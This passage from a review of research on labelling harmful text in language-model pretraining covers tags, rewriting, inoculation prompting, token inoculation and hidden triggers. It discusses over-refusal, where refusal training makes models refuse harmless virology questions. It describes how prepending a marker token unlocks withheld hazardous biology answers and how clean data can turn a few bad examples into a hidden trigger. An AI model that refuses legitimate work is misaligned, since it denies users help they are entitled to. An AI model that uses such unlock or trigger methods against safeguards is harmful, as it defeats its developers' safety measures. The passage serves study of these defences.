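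In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of labelling text. MEDA adds a rough score such as "toxicity: 0.5" to the start of a text, while INST adds a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." They labelled nine in ten of the texts that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or above, which made up about 4% of the corpus. With INST, they also labelled nine in ten of the texts scoring below 0.1 as harmless. They left the rest unlabelled so that the models would also learn to work without labels.

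Labelling toxic texts in the training data, a method called INST, reduced the probability of toxicity by 61% on average, while filtering out the same texts reduced it by only 17%. But each test prompt for the INST model began with the harmless label, and without that label the reduction was only about 7%. The filtered model's prompts had no label, so the comparison combines the effect of labels in training with the effect of an instruction during testing. It would be fairer to start the filtered model's prompts with a request for respectful text, although that model might respond to it less.

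The INST models were also slightly better at recognising offensive posts, by 1.3% on average, when given 32 labelled examples first. Filtering didn't obviously harm recognition here, probably because it removed so little text, so the improvement is only weak evidence that labels prevent naivety.

A label can also mislead. If a developer tags the three documents containing "drusk" at a threshold of 0.3, the abusive post and the novel get a bad tag and the court report a good one. A model could learn that the word appears mostly in text tagged as bad. But the courteous letter proposing to bar islanders from renting flats also gets a good tag. A filter would only have left the letter in the data, whereas the tag presents it as an example of how to write.

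### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with several other methods in models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and took the higher score. They then treated the documents differently depending on the score:

- They kept documents scoring 0 unchanged.
- They had a language model rewrite documents scoring 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks.
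- They turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. They then turned these conversations into moral lessons written like web articles.
- They also put a warning tag at random places in unsafe text, making up 5% of its length.

The models then had ordinary post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, after which all of them refused almost every harmful request in the tests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken a model's learned refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning. Each row adds something to the row above, except the second, which replaces the first.

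| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

The second row is the clearest sign of naivety in this experiment. The model trained only on the safest documents gave in more often than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. They didn't test this explanation, and the gap between the two models was only five points. Both models had also seen harmful requests in post-training, before the test, so the filtered one wasn't completely naive.

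It is harder to say how much of the later improvement comes from labelling. The refusals and moral lessons mark bad material, but they also repeatedly show the model how to respond to it before post-training starts. A model might have improved nearly as much if the researchers had added the same refusals to unaltered web text. The same uncertainty applies to Tice and colleagues' stories of well-behaved AI.

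The tags are closer to a pure label, and they lowered the success rate by about 12 points. The paper concludes that tags have to come early, because the rate was 8% for this model and about 30% for one trained with the tags only in fine-tuning. But the second model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten documents, refusals and lessons. Its 30% is best compared with the 38.8% in the first row, which means late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points. So early tags may have only a small advantage over late ones, at least in this experiment.

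The tags also let the developer control the model while it writes. At each step, a search program considers several possible continuations and checks the probability the model assigns to the warning tag coming next after each one. It discards the half with the highest probability and chooses among the rest. In effect, the program uses the model's ability to recognise harmful text to stop it from writing any. This wouldn't work with a model trained on filtered text, since it would have no tag to predict.

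None of this seems to have made the models less capable. Their average score on nine general tests was 42.8% with unaltered text and 42.9% with the rewritten documents, refusals and lessons. The paper is less clear about whether the models refused more requests unnecessarily. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but its test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful found none.

One published example shows what rewriting can lose. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that Americans bought such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that some people did very hurtful things because of racism. The published part of their conversation leaves out the place, the date and the souvenirs. The souvenirs are perhaps the most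 instructive detail, because they show that ordinary people enjoyed the lynchings. The rewrite adds a moral, but it also removes offensive material much as the Bowdlers did.

Maini and colleagues compare their method to how children learn about violence and discrimination at school and at home, where an adult supplies the context. The comparison describes their method reasonably well, but psychologists haven't clearly shown that discussing such material with children prepares them better than keeping it from them.

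### Asking for bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two groups described a stranger kind of label in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). They added an instruction asking for the bad text instead of describing it as bad, so the model trained on the text as an obedient answer. When the researchers left the instruction out after training, the model behaved badly less often than one trained on the same text without the instruction.

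In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model afterwards almost always answered in English, though still often in capitals.

The researchers attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish opening word a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The penalty is then 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, which leaves little for training to change when the instruction is present. The capitals are still surprising, so the model learns to write them regardless of the instruction.

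If this explanation is right, the instruction has to describe the behaviour to work, and the evidence mostly supports this. Tan and colleagues trained models on computer code with deliberate security flaws, which can make a model malicious on other subjects as well. Calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" during training largely prevented this, but an instruction in a similar style that mentioned only writing code did not.

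Wichers and colleagues ran the one test on toxicity. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They wanted the model to learn the persuasion without the abuse, so during training they added instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". Four of the five instructions they tried made the model less abusive afterwards than ordinary training followed by a request to be polite. The harshest wording worked best, and the model's replies were slightly more persuasive as well. The other instruction, to write something that would "trigger a moderation API", failed, perhaps because the model didn't connect those words with insults.

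The method resembles McGuire's inoculation mainly in name. McGuire gave students objections along with their refutations, while these researchers only supplied a reason for the bad behaviour that didn't involve the model's own character. An actor who plays a thief can likewise attribute the stealing to the script. Plato didn't trust this distinction between role and character, and banned the guardians from playing cowards. For these models, being given an explicit reason seems to weaken the habit considerably.

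Labelling doesn't remove the bad behaviour, however. Tan and colleagues could still get malicious answers from their treated models fairly easily with the right instruction, including one about writing code that didn't mention malice. Wichers and colleagues found that the method made two of the six models they tested more willing to behave badly when asked, but their treated Reddit model stayed less abusive than the untreated one even when asked to be mean. They also saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and point out that a developer has to know what the bad behaviour is before writing an instruction that asks for it.

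### Marking dangerous sentences

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied the idea to dangerous biology. They wanted a model that refuses hazardous questions but still answers harmless ones from the same field. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts with a finished chat model and has four steps:

1. Score every sentence in a collection of 5,000 biology papers by whether its wording is closer to laboratory work on organisms or to clinical medicine. Put a special token before the sentences nearest the laboratory end, about 40% of the total.
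2. Continue pretraining the model on these papers and on 10,000 ordinary documents. The model isn't penalised for failing to predict the special token, so it doesn't learn to write the token itself.
3. Fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token placed just before the answer, and on 500 of the same questions without the token, where the answer is a refusal. Mix in about 7,000 ordinary examples.
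4. Run the model without the token, so that it refuses.

The model therefore learns to give both a dangerous answer and a refusal to the same questions, and the token determines which it gives. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. General accuracy is an average over biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Method | Accuracy on hazardous biology | General accuracy |
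|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, which tries to erase the knowledge | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Token Inoculation scores lower because refusals count as wrong answers. Refusal training alone blocked more of the hazardous questions, but the model also began refusing harmless ones, which lowered its general accuracy by almost 32 points. The only difference between the two methods' fine-tuning data was the set of hazardous answers marked with the token.

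Marking the papers also mattered. When the researchers used the token in fine-tuning but not in the papers, accuracy on hazardous biology fell only to 36.9%. The marking was crude because the score depends on a sentence's wording, not on what anyone could do with it. In one published passage, the token comes before a textbook statement about which immune cells control the Epstein–Barr virus.

The researchers also asked the questions without answer options, and measured how well each model's refusals singled out the dangerous ones:

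selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless virology questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused).

A model scores 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often, and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. With Token Inoculation, the model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.66. With refusal training alone, it refused 94.7% of the hazardous questions and 48.2% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.49. Token Inoculation is a real improvement, but refusing three in ten harmless questions would still annoy a virology student.

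RMU hardly ever refused and usually gave wrong answers, which can still be dangerous. Other models classified 13.8% of RMU's answers to hazardous questions as containing practical detail that could help someone cause harm, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training alone.

### Whether knowledge makes refusals more precise

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answer it is withholding. To test this, they varied the share of marked answers in the fine-tuning data that were correct from 30% to 100%, keeping everything else the same. They then supplied the token to measure how much hazardous biology each model had retained. Across 24 runs, models that had retained more also tended to refuse more selectively. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

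This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models would be, because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves. But a model fine-tuned on 70% wrong answers has also learned a lot of false biology, which could make it worse at recognizing hazardous questions in ways that simple ignorance wouldn't. All of the models had also learned the subject in pretraining, so none started out ignorant of it.

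The result seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, whose model refused medical questions best after they had removed nearly all its medical knowledge. But their model only had to distinguish medical questions from everyday requests, while Lee and colleagues' model had to distinguish hazardous virology questions from harmless ones that use the same words. Perhaps removing a model's knowledge of a subject helps it refuse all questions about that subject, but makes it harder for the model to refuse only the harmful ones.

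Distinguishing abuse from harmless messages is more like distinguishing the two kinds of virology, which makes Token Inoculation promising for toxicity. But nobody seems to have tried it on toxic text. Lee and colleagues tested it only on dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security.

Their method also assumes that users never have the model's weights (its parameters). Typing the token into a question doesn't unlock anything, and it made the model refuse slightly more often. But anyone who runs the model can put the token at the start of its answer, which returns accuracy on hazardous biology to 80.4%. The token then makes the hidden material easy to reach, as Martial's appendix did for young Juan. EleutherAI's filtered models are safer in this respect because they have no hidden answers to unlock.

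### When more labelled text makes things worse

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to explain a label to the model before using it. They invented a word for a special mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. In these documents, AIs give dangerous advice or deceive people while in the mode, and commentary explains that they behave well outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with an instruction placing the model in the mode.

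Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instruction but had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of bad behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, led to risky advice less often and did about as well on the broader tests.

More documents didn't always help. In this series of runs, 10 million tokens of documents had little effect. The rates of bad behaviour then fell as the researchers added more. They were lowest with 300 million tokens, at 26% on risky advice and 19% on the broader tests. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose to 38% and 26%, still below those without any documents.

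O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model began to learn the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it. Other researchers have found that when models are trained on statements qualified by phrases such as "this is false" or "this happens only when", they can learn the statement but not the qualification. The explanation is untested here, but it resembles Locke's worry that forbidding a vice teaches it to small children.

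The model also gave risky advice when the prompt named a mode other than the label. It did so 38% of the time when told it was in "sandbox" mode and 51% of the time when told it was in "quarantine" mode. The method didn't work reliably on other sizes of model either. It had no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters, and at 550 billion it helped on the broader tests but not noticeably on risky advice.

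### How clean text can strengthen a label

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that a small set of bad examples can be almost harmless on its own but become harmful when a developer adds clean examples.

Their clearest experiment has nothing to do with abuse. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. (Models can pass on habits through text that seems unrelated to them, though researchers don't fully understand how.)

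Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the original lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to either. It mostly attaches it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the habit stays hidden when someone asks about anything else. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit. Training on them shows that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the habit when someone mentions Michael in conversation is

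L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)],

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. Unrelated clean examples, with q at 0, leave it at 0.03.

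The same thing happened with inoculation prompting. Researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. With that instruction, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers made 80% of the examples honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a developer who tested the model only that way would have missed the increase.

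Any corpus with labels on its bad text has this structure, because it contains a little marked bad text and a lot of similar unmarked text. The developer partly wants the model to tie the bad behaviour to the tag, but this becomes a problem if other people can supply the tag or something like it. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, an instruction that only resembled the original still produced malicious answers 9.5% of the time.

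The finding also means that labelled data is harder to check. A developer who trains a trial model on the labelled examples alone may see almost no harm and approve them, then unintentionally create a hidden trigger by mixing them with clean text. Testing the full mixture, with and without the label, would catch this problem. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining, so it isn't known whether the tags that Korbak, Maini and their colleagues used have the same effect.
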